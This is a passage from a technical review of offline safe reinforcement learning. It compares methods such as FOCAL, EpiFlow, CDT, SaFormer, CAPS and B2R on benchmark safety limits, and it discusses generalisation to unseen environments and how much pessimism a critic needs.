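The squared term keeps the new action close to the recorded one. The other term moves it towards higher estimated reward in a feasible state, or lower estimated hazard in an infeasible one. The constants λ_r and λ_h set the size of these adjustments. Each record contributes to only one of the two aims, so FOCAL does not need a weight that trades reward against hazard. But â may not be a recorded action, so the policy can still exploit the critics' errors near the recorded actions, even though the critics are trained in-sample.

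FOCAL leaves out two kinds of record. The first is dangerous actions in feasible states, so that it does not imitate, for example, a driver who held speed where braking was possible. The second is apparently safe actions in infeasible states. These are contradictory, because a state should be no more hazardous than its safest action, and Keswani and colleagues attribute them to errors in the networks. On AntVelocity, these contradictory records made up less than 5 per cent of the training data, and leaving them out made little difference.

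The expectile can produce the same contradiction without any error in the critic. In the lorry example, V(s) was 1.57 and braking had a hazard of −1. FOCAL would discard the records of drivers who braked, keep those of drivers who held their speed, and rely on the hazard critic to shift the kept actions towards braking. FISOR would keep both sets of records and give braking more weight.

At deployment, FOCAL generates 16 actions by decoding random codes. The spread of these codes is −V(s), limited to between 0.1 and 1. V(s) rises with danger, so the spread shrinks and the proposed actions become more typical of the trained policy in more dangerous states. FOCAL removes the proposals that the critic classifies as unsafe and carries out the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it carries out the least hazardous proposal.

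Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 DSRL tasks, nearly the same set as in the FISOR paper, with the same limits. Both methods stayed within the limit on every task. Each cell gives the average normalised reward, then the average normalised cost.

| Simulator | Tasks | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 9 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
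| MetaDrive | 9 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

FOCAL earned clearly more reward than FISOR on the robot tasks, but in the driving simulator it earned about the same reward and incurred nearly three times the safety cost. FOCAL is much faster, which matters for a car that has to react. It took 1.43 seconds to run 1,000 steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

Some policies were unsafe even though the average cost was within the limit. On CarGoal2, the mean cost across three training runs was 0.65, where 1 is the permitted cost, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs cannot be negative, one of the three policies must have incurred about 1.9 times the permitted cost.

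### What FOCAL's ablations show about danger

Keswani and colleagues compared the adjustable spread with three fixed ones. These are the normalised costs on the two tasks where the choice affected safety:

| Task | Fixed at 1.0 | Fixed at 0.5 | Fixed at 0.1 | Adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| DroneRun | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.58 |

Sampling narrowly in every state was the most dangerous option on DroneRun, possibly because a narrow spread makes a rare but necessary action less likely to appear among the 16 proposals. Adjusting the spread worked better on both tasks, but it depends on the same hazard estimate that may be wrong in an unfamiliar state.

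Replacing the policy's training objective with weighted imitation also made FOCAL less stable. On AntVelocity and DroneCircle, that version exceeded the cost limit at several points during training, while the original stayed below it.

The hazard critic made many mistakes even in ordinary tests. Keswani and colleagues counted a step as unsafe if a violation occurred then or later in the episode. The critic classified the action as feasible in 12.5 per cent of unsafe steps on CarCircle, 22.1 per cent on AntCircle and 25.7 per cent on DroneRun. Some of these actions may have been harmless, with the violation caused by a later mistake. Still, the figures show why a low average cost does not guarantee safety in every state, and Keswani and colleagues say that FOCAL provides no such guarantee.

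FOCAL was also trained on less data. With a random quarter of the trajectories, it stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks tested, although its cost on DroneCircle rose from 0 to 0.53. Another test used only the fifth of trajectories with the lowest costs. FOCAL then had zero cost on three speed-limit tasks, but its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on AntVelocity and from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper. These low-cost trajectories still contained violations, with average cost returns between 10 and 19, so the critic had some examples of danger. Neither test removed a chosen set of states, so neither shows how FOCAL would behave when it meets a hazard missing from its data, such as a lorry.

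### EpiFlow and the best safe reward

FISOR and FOCAL estimate reward and hazard separately, so the reward estimate for a state may come from a continuation that later becomes unsafe. *EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) instead estimates how much reward is available without any violation. The critic takes a state and a reward target z. Its ideal value is non-negative only if some policy can earn at least z from that state and stay safe throughout.

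In the earlier junction example, drive A earned 110 with violations and drive B earned 80 without any. If these are the only continuations, and ignoring discounting, 80 is the highest target achievable without violations. EpiFlow finds this target by repeatedly halving the range of possible targets, then trains the policy to choose actions that keep the target achievable. It uses expectile regression to train the critic only on recorded actions.

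The critic's estimates tended to reflect only whether a state was safe, regardless of z. To prevent this, EpiFlow penalises estimates that exceed either the best unconstrained reward minus z or the best safety value available from the state. In plots of the learned values, the penalty restored their dependence on z.

Tayal and colleagues compared EpiFlow with their own runs of FISOR. EpiFlow's normalised reward was 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.81 on Ant, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 for FISOR, all with zero cost. Both methods scored much lower on Hopper, where EpiFlow reached 0.15 and FISOR 0.02. Keswani and colleagues report 0.14 for FISOR on Hopper, so the scores for the two newer methods in the EpiFlow and FOCAL papers are not directly comparable.

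EpiFlow still incurred small costs on some tasks, which Tayal and colleagues attribute to sparse data near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where errors can set the reward target slightly too high. The theory also assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. If outcomes were random, EpiFlow would need the worst possible next state, but each entry in the dataset records only the one that occurred. For example, entries from cars that crossed the crest on clear days do not show that a lorry could have been there.

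### Steering back towards familiar states

Another line of work assumes that the policy will sometimes reach states outside the dataset. *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) adds a recovery policy to behaviour cloning, which moves a robot towards positions that are common in the demonstrations.

They first train a network to convert each camera image into a point in three-dimensional space, so that moving the robot's gripper by some amount moves the point by the same amount. A second network estimates the density ρ of demonstrated points around any position, given where the object was at the start. The recovery action follows the gradient of ρ, the direction in which the density rises fastest. The robot combines this action with the ordinary one:

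action = w × imitation + (1 − w) × recovery

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the density. If w = 0.2, the recovery policy supplies 80 per cent of the action. As the gripper returns to positions that are common in the dataset, the imitation policy again supplies most of the action.

Reichlin and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one. With 120 demonstrations, plain imitation succeeded in 25 per cent of trials, and adding recovery raised this to 55 per cent. When they pushed the gripper in a random direction at the start, imitation succeeded in 10 per cent of trials and the combined policy in 70 per cent. On a second task, pushing the object across the table, adding recovery raised success only from 20 to 25 per cent.

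The recovery policy had some experience beyond the demonstrations, because the image network trained on separate recordings of the arm moving as evenly as possible through its workspace. These recordings included positions that the demonstrations might lack. Similar coverage would be harder to arrange for cars on public roads.

Reichlin and colleagues measured task completion but no safety cost, so their results do not show whether the robot recovered safely. A familiar position can also be dangerous in a new situation. For a car approaching the stopped lorry, the most familiar position and speed might be the middle of the lane at 20 metres per second. Unless the density estimate takes the lorry into account, the recovery policy could steer the car into it.

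### Recognising what an unfamiliar state resembles

Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2024), in *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to make the policy itself extrapolate better. Their method, SRDP, trains a diffusion policy to perform an additional task. The network converts the state and a noisy action into a shared set of internal features. One output uses these features to predict the noise, as an ordinary diffusion policy does, and another uses them to reconstruct the state. The training loss is

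noise-prediction error + λ × state-reconstruction error

plus a term that favours actions with high estimated reward. Here λ sets the importance of reconstruction. To reconstruct the state, the features have to preserve information that the policy might otherwise discard. The hope is that an unfamiliar state then produces features similar to those of related familiar states, which would lead to a suitable action. The reconstruction output has no role once training ends.

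Ada and colleagues tested SRDP on a navigation task after removing several regions of states from the dataset, including the region around the goal. They report a 167 per cent improvement over the competing baseline. This tests performance in unseen states more directly than DSRL's filters do, because the researchers chose which states to remove. But their formulation has a reward and no separate safety cost, so the result is evidence of useful extrapolation but does not show that the policy avoided dangerous routes.

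PROCO, the method of Xue and colleagues, includes a safety cost, and its simulated continuations can leave the recorded states. It made FISOR much safer on data without violations, so a policy can evidently learn to avoid some dangers absent from the logs. However, the simulations start from recorded states and their models learn from the same logs, so the simulations are unlikely to include a lorry beyond the crest of a hill if no logged driver met one.

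## Can one trained policy obey a safety limit it was not trained for?

A safety limit can change after training even if the roads, the car and the traffic stay the same. For example, a regulator may tighten it. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that sprays crops. Its reward is the area it covers and its cost is the energy it uses, so the limit depends on how much charge the battery has that day. A planner may also want to compare the effects of several limits before choosing one.

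Methods with a Lagrange multiplier need retraining for each of these changes. During training, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ to suit one value of κ, and the policy adapts to λ. The finished policy takes only the state as input, so changing κ afterwards has no effect on it. For example, if training with κ = 20 produces a car whose drives have an average cost of about 20, that average will stay the same when κ is changed to 5. Varying κ during training could make the multiplier unstable and cause training to diverge, according to *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

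An alternative is a policy π(a|s, κ) that takes the safety limit κ as an input. The network accepts any value of κ, but its behaviour may not change correctly as κ changes.

### A target reward and a cost budget

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) predicts the next action in a sequence from the ten most recent steps. For each step, its input contains the state, the action, how much reward the policy should still earn and how much cost it may still incur.

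In training, both of these numbers come from hindsight. If a recorded driver went on to earn a reward of 80 and incur a cost of 10 after some step, CDT labels the step with 80 and 10 and learns to predict the driver's action. At deployment, the user supplies the first pair of numbers, and CDT then repeats three steps:

1. It predicts a probability distribution over actions and samples one.
2. The car carries out the action and measures the reward r and the cost c.
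3. CDT subtracts r from the target reward and c from the cost budget.

If the target reward is 180 and the cost budget is 10, a step in which the car earns 2 and clips a lane marking reduces the target to 178 and the budget to 9. This subtraction tracks the cost but does not enforce the limit. If the car has used up its budget and clips another marking, the budget becomes −1. Future costs cannot be negative, so no recorded step has a negative cost label, and CDT has to extrapolate. CDT also needs the car's reward and cost at every step, which may not be available on real roads.

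### Relabelling impossible targets

The two targets can conflict. Among the five example drives, only the reckless one earned more than 200, and it had a cost of 35. If the user asks for a reward of 220 at a cost of 10, no recorded drive meets both targets. CDT might aim for the reward and break the limit, or keep the limit and earn less.

To make it keep the limit, CDT adds relabelled copies of safe trajectories to the dataset before training. For this request, the most rewarding drive within the limit is the brisk one, with a reward of 180 and a cost of 4. CDT copies it, adds 220 − 180 = 40 to every reward label and adds 10 − 4 = 6 to every cost label. If the driver had a reward of 90 and a cost of 1 still to come at the halfway point, the labels change as follows:

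| Point in the drive | Original labels (reward / cost) | New labels (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 180 / 4 | 220 / 10 |
| Halfway | 90 / 1 | 130 / 7 |
| End | 0 / 0 | 40 / 6 |

The states and actions stay the same, so CDT learns to drive like the brisk driver when given the impossible target. CDT repeats the procedure for many random targets, with costs drawn from between the lowest and highest in the dataset.

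Relabelling cut CDT's average normalised cost from 1.54 to 0.72 on five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 10. Without relabelling, CDT was unsafe on all five tasks, and its normalised reward was only slightly higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.83. In a separate test, raising the target reward eventually pushed the version without relabelling over the cost limit, while the full method remained safe.

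Random sampling of actions also mattered. A version that always took one predicted action had an average cost of 4.55, mainly because it incurred 17.53 times the permitted cost on CarRun. An ordinary Decision Transformer with a cost target added to its input had an average cost of 4.42, so giving a sequence model a target was not enough to keep its cost within that target.

These were early results on a few tasks, and CDT broke the limit much more often in the later DSRL comparison.

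### Why looser limits are the easier test

CDT's transfer test varied the target cost, kept the target reward fixed, and compared CDT with an imitation policy that takes the cost limit as an extra input. For targets between the lowest and highest recorded costs, CDT's actual cost followed the target closely and stayed below it. For targets above the highest recorded cost, CDT's cost levelled off. The imitation policy did worse at these higher targets, with a much higher cost on CarRun and a much lower reward on other tasks.

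If a policy's cost levels off at the highest recorded cost, say 70, the policy is safe under a looser limit of 100, although it may miss some reward. But a policy whose cost levels off at the lowest recorded cost, say 15, will break a stricter limit of 5.

The transfer test extrapolated only towards looser limits. CDT's stated goal covers only limits between the lowest and highest recorded costs. Relabelling has the same restriction, because it has no safe drive to copy if every recorded drive exceeds the limit.

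### SaFormer and the strict end of the data

Few recorded trajectories may meet a strict limit, even one within the recorded range. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) chose its limits according to how many recorded trajectories met them. Its model is another transformer whose inputs include a cost limit and the remaining budget, but it also checks its actions before taking them.

At each step, SaFormer predicts which future rewards are compatible with the budget, samples 128 of them as reward targets and generates an action for each. A second network predicts the future cost of each action. SaFormer discards the actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget and takes the one with the highest reward target among the rest. The second network learns from the costs that followed in the data, without bootstrapping. It therefore estimates the cost of continuing with the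 recorded policies, which may differ from the cost of continuing with SaFormer.

Zhang and colleagues used existing recordings of three simulated robots and took the total torque of the motors as the cost. For each of nine datasets, they trained one SaFormer model and tested it at four cost limits, set at the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of the recorded costs. On the three datasets for HalfCheetah, a running robot, SaFormer met 11 of the 12 limits.

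This was a fairly mild test, since the four limits for one of these datasets were all between 4,490 and 4,526, a difference of less than 1 per cent. SaFormer failed only at the strictest limit on the smallest dataset, which has 202 trajectories. About 20 of them had costs below the limit of 3,928, but SaFormer's average cost was 4,203. Zhang and colleagues suggest the dataset was too small for a transformer to learn the safe actions well.

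The results for all nine datasets show a clearer difference between strict and loose limits:

| Limit set at | Limits met, of 9 |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4 |
| 20th percentile | 7 |
| 30th percentile | 6 |
| 50th percentile | 9 |

On one dataset for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, SaFormer had a cost of 3,039 under a limit of 1,877. Roughly doubling the limit to 3,839 raised its cost only to 3,384. SaFormer met the looser limit largely because that limit was above its usual cost.

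Much of SaFormer's success came from the second network. With the three looser limits on each of the nine datasets, SaFormer exceeded 5 of the 27 limits with this network and 22 without it. On one HalfCheetah dataset, changing the input limit from 4,215 to 4,224 or 4,266 barely affected the version without the second network, whose cost stayed at about 4,305.

### Switching between a fast policy and a cautious one

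Chemingui and colleagues' constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) does not use a safety limit in training. Its basic version trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost. The two policies share most of a network, partly because a policy trained separately to minimise cost tends to be too conservative. CAPS also trains a reward critic Q_r and a cost critic Q_c.

At each step, both policies propose an action. CAPS keeps an action a if

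cost so far + Q_c(s, a) ≤ κ

and takes the remaining action with the highest Q_r. If neither action passes, it takes the one with the lower Q_c.

Suppose the car has already incurred a cost of 4. The fast policy proposes an action with an estimated future cost of 8, for a total of 12. The cautious policy proposes one with an estimated future cost of 1, for a total of 5. If the limit κ is 10, CAPS has to take the cautious action. If κ is 20, both totals are within the limit, and CAPS takes the fast action if its estimated reward is higher. CAPS uses κ only to check these totals, so the operator can change it without retraining.

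Q_c estimates the future cost assuming the cautious policy takes over after the proposed action. CAPS can therefore drive fast as long as the cautious policy could still finish within the limit. If Q_c is too low, CAPS will switch to the cautious policy too late. Including the cost so far helps, because past violations make CAPS more cautious for the rest of the drive.

Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound for the case where the cost estimates are perfect. At step t of an episode with T steps, the expected remaining cost is at most

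max(V_c(s), κ − cost so far) + (T − t)ε

Here V_c(s) is the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state s. The influence of chance is measured by ε, the largest difference in V_c between two states that could follow the same action. If chance plays no part, ε is zero. If ε is 0.01 and 1,000 steps remain, the bound allows 10 extra units of cost, which would double a limit of 10. A hidden lorry could make ε much larger, because the same action might lead to a clear road or an unavoidable crash.

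### CAPS and CDT at individual limits

Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS and CDT on all 38 DSRL tasks at six settings, without retraining either method between limits. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method was safe. These results are for the version of CAPS that uses implicit Q-learning.

| Limit in SafetyGymnasium | Limit elsewhere | CAPS | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 18 | 11 |
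| 20 | 10 | 28 | 16 |
| 30 | 15 | 31 | 19 |
| 40 | 20 | 33 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 33 | 22 |
| 80 | 40 | 33 | 25 |

CAPS was safe on more tasks than the other method at every setting, but both did much worse under strict limits. DSRL's usual average over three limits doesn't show this drop. CAPS was safe on 34 tasks by that average, but on only 28 at the strictest of the three limits.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to CDT, which needs a target reward for each limit. DSRL's developers chose targets by hand for their own limits, and Chemingui and colleagues had to estimate targets for the new ones. However, CAPS also did better at the original limits.

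Multiplying the normalised costs by the limits gives the actual costs, which show how far each method responded to a change of limit:

| Task | Limits | CDT's costs | CAPS's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 5, 15, 30 | 11, 19, 29 | 0, 8, 23 |
| AntCircle | 5, 15, 30 | 31, 41, 48 | 1, 1, 6 |
| PointButton1 | 10, 30, 60 | 96, 108, 116 | 14, 11, 20 |

On BallCircle, CDT's cost changed with the limit but exceeded it at the two stricter settings. On PointButton1, a sixfold change in the limit changed CDT's cost by only about a fifth. CAPS was much safer on these tasks, although it exceeded the limit of 10 on PointButton1. CDT did better on some other tasks. On HalfCheetahVelocity, for example, it met the strictest limit with a normalised reward of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for CAPS.

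Most of CAPS's failures under strict limits occur because its cautious policy exceeds the limit too, so switching to that policy cannot keep the car within it. When Chemingui and colleagues ran the cautious policy alone, its average cost was above the strictest limit on 16 tasks. CAPS failed on all 16 and on only four others.

Training a policy to minimise cost did not always make it safe. On DroneRun, the policy trained to minimise cost had an average cost of 72, compared with 32 for the policy trained to maximise reward.

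Using four or eight policies, each trained for a different compromise between reward and cost, was not clearly better than using two. The basic version also trained much faster than CDT, taking about 24 minutes on HalfCheetahVelocity compared with CDT's 154.

### Treating the limit as a ceiling

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that CDT misuses the cost limit. CDT treats both the target reward and the target cost as amounts the policy should reach, but a cost limit is a ceiling. If the limit is 10, a drive with a cost of 4 is just as acceptable as one with a cost of 10. CDT nevertheless associates a limit of 10 mainly with drives that went on to cost about 10, and the dataset may contain few of these.

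Drives close to the speed limit can also be poor training examples. In a simplified driving task, Su and colleagues penalised any speed above 10. A policy trained only on cars travelling at exactly 10 kept overshooting and correcting, while one that also learned from slower cars stayed below the limit.

Their method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), first discards every trajectory that exceeds the limit. It then adds κ − C(τ) to every cost label in each remaining trajectory τ, so that each starts with a budget of κ. With a limit of 10, the slow drive's cost labels rise by 10 and the brisk drive's by 6. CDT's relabelling raises cost labels in the same way, but only in extra copies of trajectories at or near the best safe ones. B2R changes every safe trajectory and leaves the reward labels unchanged. It also encodes the order of the steps differently.

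Su and colleagues tested whether a safety margin would be enough to fix CDT by setting its target cost at 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the real limit. On CarCircle, CDT's cost fell steadily with the target, from 0.90 to 0.61 times the limit. On a MetaDrive task with medium road difficulty and medium traffic, it stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 times the limit at every target. B2R's cost on that task was 0.63 times the limit.

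B2R was safe on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks when its results were averaged over three safety limits. Each policy was trained for a single limit, so these results do not show that a B2R policy can adapt to a new one. This version is unlikely to adapt, because every training trajectory starts with the same budget.

Su and colleagues also made a version for several limits. They prepared separate datasets for limits of 10, 20 and 40, combined them and trained one policy on the result. The table compares its normalised costs with those of policies trained for one limit each:

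| Task | Policy | Limit 10 | Limit 20 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy roads, sparse traffic | Shared | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| | Separate | 0.26 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| BallCircle | Shared | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| | Separate | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| AntVelocity | Shared | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| | Separate | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The shared policy met the limit in eight of nine cases, as did the separate policies. At the strictest limit, its cost was higher than theirs on all three tasks. This is evidence that one network can store several levels of caution, but the test used only the three limits from training. A limit of 15 would have tested interpolation, and a limit of 5 extrapolation to a stricter limit.

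B2R can work under strict limits if it is trained for them. With limits of 10 in SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere, its normalised costs were 0.98 on BallCircle and 0.58 on DroneCircle, and it earned more reward than FISOR on both. But a strict limit makes B2R discard more trajectories, and it can become unsafe when few remain. In another test with a limit of 10, Su and colleagues kept only a random 5 per cent of the safe trajectories, and the normalised cost rose to 2.50 on BallCircle and 2.37 on DroneCircle. When they kept 20 per cent, the cost was below 1 on both tasks.

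### Limits below anything in the data

The hardest case for safety is a limit that no recorded trajectory meets. To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed every trajectory with a cost below 3,928 from the small HalfCheetah dataset and set five stricter limits. They then let SaFormer collect 200 new trajectories in the simulator and continue training.

| Limit | Cost after offline training | Cost after further training |
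|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 4,046 | 3,656 |
| 3,750 | 4,088 | 3,691 |
| 3,800 | 4,139 | 3,722 |
| 3,850 | 4,163 | 3,785 |
| 3,900 | 4,164 | 3,837 |

After offline training, SaFormer missed all five limits. Lowering the limit by 200 reduced its cost by only about 120. Further training solved the problem but required new trials. For a real car, those trials would be real drives, and the first would use a policy that still breaks the limit.

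CDT and B2R have no obvious way to handle such a limit, because CDT would have no safe trajectory to relabel and B2R would discard its entire dataset. CAPS has a better chance because its cost critic uses bootstrapping, which makes stitching possible. Its cautious policy could then be safer than any complete drive in its data, as in the junction example.

The CAPS experiments did not test whether a policy can obey a limit below every cost in its training data, because Chemingui and colleagues kept the low-cost trajectories. Even the limit of 5 was not below all the recorded costs on BallCircle or DroneCircle, since B2R had complete trajectories within that limit to train on. DSRL's filter could set up this test by deleting every trajectory with a cost below 15. Running CAPS with a limit of 5 would then show whether its cautious policy can achieve a lower cost than any trajectory left in the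 data.

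## Does a safe policy stay safe in an environment it has never seen?

A policy that stays within its cost limit in one town may exceed it in another with steeper roads or heavier traffic. Researchers describe such differences with a *contextual Markov decision process*, in which each context c, such as one town on one day, has its own decision process M(c).

Tests of *zero-shot policy transfer* run a policy in contexts that are missing from the training data. The policy's *generalisation gap* is its average return in the training contexts minus its average return in the test contexts.

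The difficulty of the test depends on how researchers choose the test contexts. If they draw the training and test contexts from the same distribution, the policy is tested in new towns that resemble the old ones. If every training town is dry and every test town is icy, the training data may not contain the information the policy needs. The difficulty also depends on whether the policy can observe the context. If a car can detect ice, it can brake earlier on it. Otherwise, it must drive in a way that suits both dry and icy roads.

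Lin, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, add a safety cost to this framework. They require the expected cost return to stay within the limit κ in every context:

C(π, c) ≤ κ for every context c

A limit that applies in every context is stricter than a limit on the average over contexts. Suppose a driving policy has an expected cost of 0 in nine towns and 50 in the tenth. Its average is 5, which meets a limit of 10, but the car is unsafe in the tenth town.

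### What reward-only tests found

Most tests of offline learning in new environments have measured reward but not safety cost. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with automatically generated levels. For each game, they recorded a million steps by online-trained players on 200 levels. They then trained policies offline on these recordings and tested them on 100 other levels.

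Plain imitation scored higher on the new levels than three offline algorithms with critics (BCQ, CQL and IQL) and two sequence models, including Decision Transformer. The sequence models scored only slightly lower than imitation on the training levels, but the gap was wider on the new levels. Imitation also scored highest when half of the data came from a player about half as good as the expert. None of the offline methods did as well as the online algorithm that produced the data.

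The result for mixed data was surprising because offline algorithms usually match or beat imitation on such data. Mediratta and colleagues therefore trained and tested the same methods on a single level, where the offline algorithms matched or beat imitation on most games. The offline algorithms fell behind only when the data came from many levels.

With mixed data, all the methods had a similar average gap between training and test levels, so imitation's lead on new levels came mostly from having learned the training levels better. IQL, for example, struggled to learn from 200 levels at once. An operator who saw only the test scores might try to fix the algorithm's behaviour in new towns when it had not yet learned to drive in the training towns.

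More varied data helped considerably. Keeping the dataset at a million steps but spreading it over as many as 100,000 levels raised the scores on new levels, while the training scores barely changed. Increasing the data from one million to ten million steps on the same 200 levels had only a slight effect. For a car, this suggests that logs from more streets would help more than extra drives along the same streets. But Mediratta and colleagues also trained a new player to demonstrate for each number of levels, and a player that has practised on 100,000 levels may have more general habits, which would make it a better example to copy.

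They also tested the methods on WebShop, a simulated shopping website where the policy must find the product described in an instruction. Imitation again had the highest average score on new instructions, but with longer training, all the methods improved on the training instructions and got worse on the new ones.

The algorithms behind these results date from 2021 or earlier, and newer methods generalise better. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) learns a model of the games from offline data and trains a policy inside it, concentrating on the most informative imagined scenarios. It outperformed the offline algorithms it was compared with on held-out levels of all seven Procgen games tested.

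### When a small gap means little

A policy can score about the same on training levels and new levels because it transfers well or because it has learned nothing. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore recommends comparing both scores with those of a policy that acts at random on the same levels. Keshari trained policies online for eight Procgen games. In Heist, the trained policies averaged 2.88 on new levels, while random actions averaged 3.15. Longer training raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random actions, but did not improve the score on new levels.

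Some offline results may have the same weakness. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, the imitation baseline scored 2.1 on held-out Heist levels, below Keshari's random score. The two experiments used different test procedures, so this comparison is only a reason to run a random baseline.

The result also depends on whether a policy samples from its action probabilities or always takes the most probable action. In Miner, Keshari's policies scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled and 0.60 when they took the most probable action, compared with 1.17 for random play. In Fruitbot, sampling did worse. The Constrained Decision Transformer's safety cost rose far above the limit when it did not sample. A safety test should therefore choose actions the same way as the deployed car.

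A policy that does nothing is the least informative one for cost. For example, a parked car has no collisions in either town, so its cost gap is zero.

### Is the critic or the policy at fault?

Poor results in new states could come from a critic that estimates values badly or from a policy that makes poor use of good estimates. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that the policy was often responsible. A policy could be accurate in states like those in the data and still choose badly in unfamiliar states during testing. Using data with broader coverage helped, even when the recorded behaviour was worse, and so did adjusting the policy during the test.

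This work dealt with unfamiliar states within one environment, but it is also relevant to new environments. Making the critic more accurate on recorded roads does not determine what the policy will do on an unrecorded one. The remedy, broader coverage by worse drivers, has a safety drawback because it puts more dangerous driving in the logs.

### How much pessimism is too much?

Offline algorithms use pessimism to avoid overrating unfamiliar actions, but researchers disagree about how much they need. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) favours mild pessimism. It argues that in-sample learning, which trains the critic only on recorded actions, seems too conservative when the best action is missing from the data. If every logged driver braked either too gently or too hard, moderate braking might be best, and the critic's estimate of its value could be reasonably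 accurate. The paper recommends trusting such estimates to a limited extent and restricting how far they spread through bootstrapping.

Weltevrede and colleagues argue that for new environments the structure of pessimism matters more than the amount. In their example, a robot arm with a shoulder and an elbow is fixed to a point on a circle, and its hand has to reach the centre. The arm trains at four points, 90 degrees apart, and is then tested all the way round the circle. Rotating the whole scene does not change which torques are best, so a policy that has learned this symmetry can work from any point.

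The amount of pessimism, η, is the largest difference between an action's true value and its pessimistic estimate. Pessimism is symmetric if each action has the same estimate in corresponding states at all four training points.

Their first theorem says that, under symmetric pessimism, the policy is optimal at the test points with high probability if the best action's estimate exceeds the estimates of all worse actions by a large enough margin. The required margin depends on the network, the training states, the true values and the desired probability, but not on η.

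The proof starts from an idealised collection of infinitely many networks that respects the symmetry perfectly. It bounds how far a single network, trained at only four points, can differ from that ideal. If the best action leads by more than this bound, the network still ranks it first.

The second theorem shows that less pessimistic estimates can generalise worse. In some problems, a slightly pessimistic but asymmetric set of estimates is certain to give a suboptimal policy at the test points, while a far more pessimistic but symmetric set gives an optimal one. Both sets give optimal behaviour at the training points, so the difference would not show up in training performance.

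A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose actions A and B are equally good, perhaps because the elbow can bend either way, and action C is slightly worse. The data contain few examples of B at 0 degrees and few examples of A at 90 degrees.

| Action | True value | Mild estimate at 0° | Mild estimate at 90° | Average of the two | Severe estimate at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
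| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −9.1 |

The mild estimates are never wrong by more than 0.4, and they lead to a best action at both training points. But if the network averages them at 45 degrees, C ranks first. The severe estimates are wrong by as much as 10, yet A ranks first everywhere. A real network does not simply average its training points, and the loss here is only 0.1, but the theorem allows much larger losses.

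Weltevrede and colleagues also trained ordinary, finite networks on the arm task. Each cell shows the average return over 50 runs, first at the training points and then at the test points.

| Pessimism | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.98 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Asymmetric | 0.98 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.23 |

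The comparison is clearest at η = 0.1 and η = 1, where every policy was perfect in training but only the symmetric pessimism policies transferred well. At η = 10, the asymmetric policy also failed in training, so its poor test result is not just a failure to generalise.

Symmetric pessimism transferred poorly at 0.01 and better as the amount increased, possibly because stronger pessimism widened the gap between the best action and the rest. The results therefore support the claim that severe pessimism can be harmless, but not the claim that any amount works equally well.

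The two sides of the dispute largely address different questions. The case for mild pessimism is about unrecorded actions in one environment, where excessive caution can rule out the best action. The theorems assume that the best action already ranks first at the training points and are about whether it will still rank first elsewhere.

### Teaching the symmetry

In the theorems, the network learns from a given set of pessimistic estimates. In real offline learning, those estimates depend on the logs. Suppose a city's logs include many careful drives on north-south streets but few on east-west ones. Compass direction should not affect how a car brakes, yet a pessimistic critic may produce different estimates for the two kinds of street.

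*Data augmentation* can correct this by using altered copies of the records, such as rotations by 90 degrees. The usual method adds the copies to the dataset and trains as before. Weltevrede and colleagues compared this with a *consistency loss*, which penalises the policy for giving different outputs for a state and its rotated copy. This penalty only encourages the outputs to match, so the policy still needs the ordinary training objective to learn good ones.

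They collected data at only one of the four points and trained the offline algorithm IQL. These are its average test returns over 20 runs:

| Dataset | No augmentation | Rotated copies added | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

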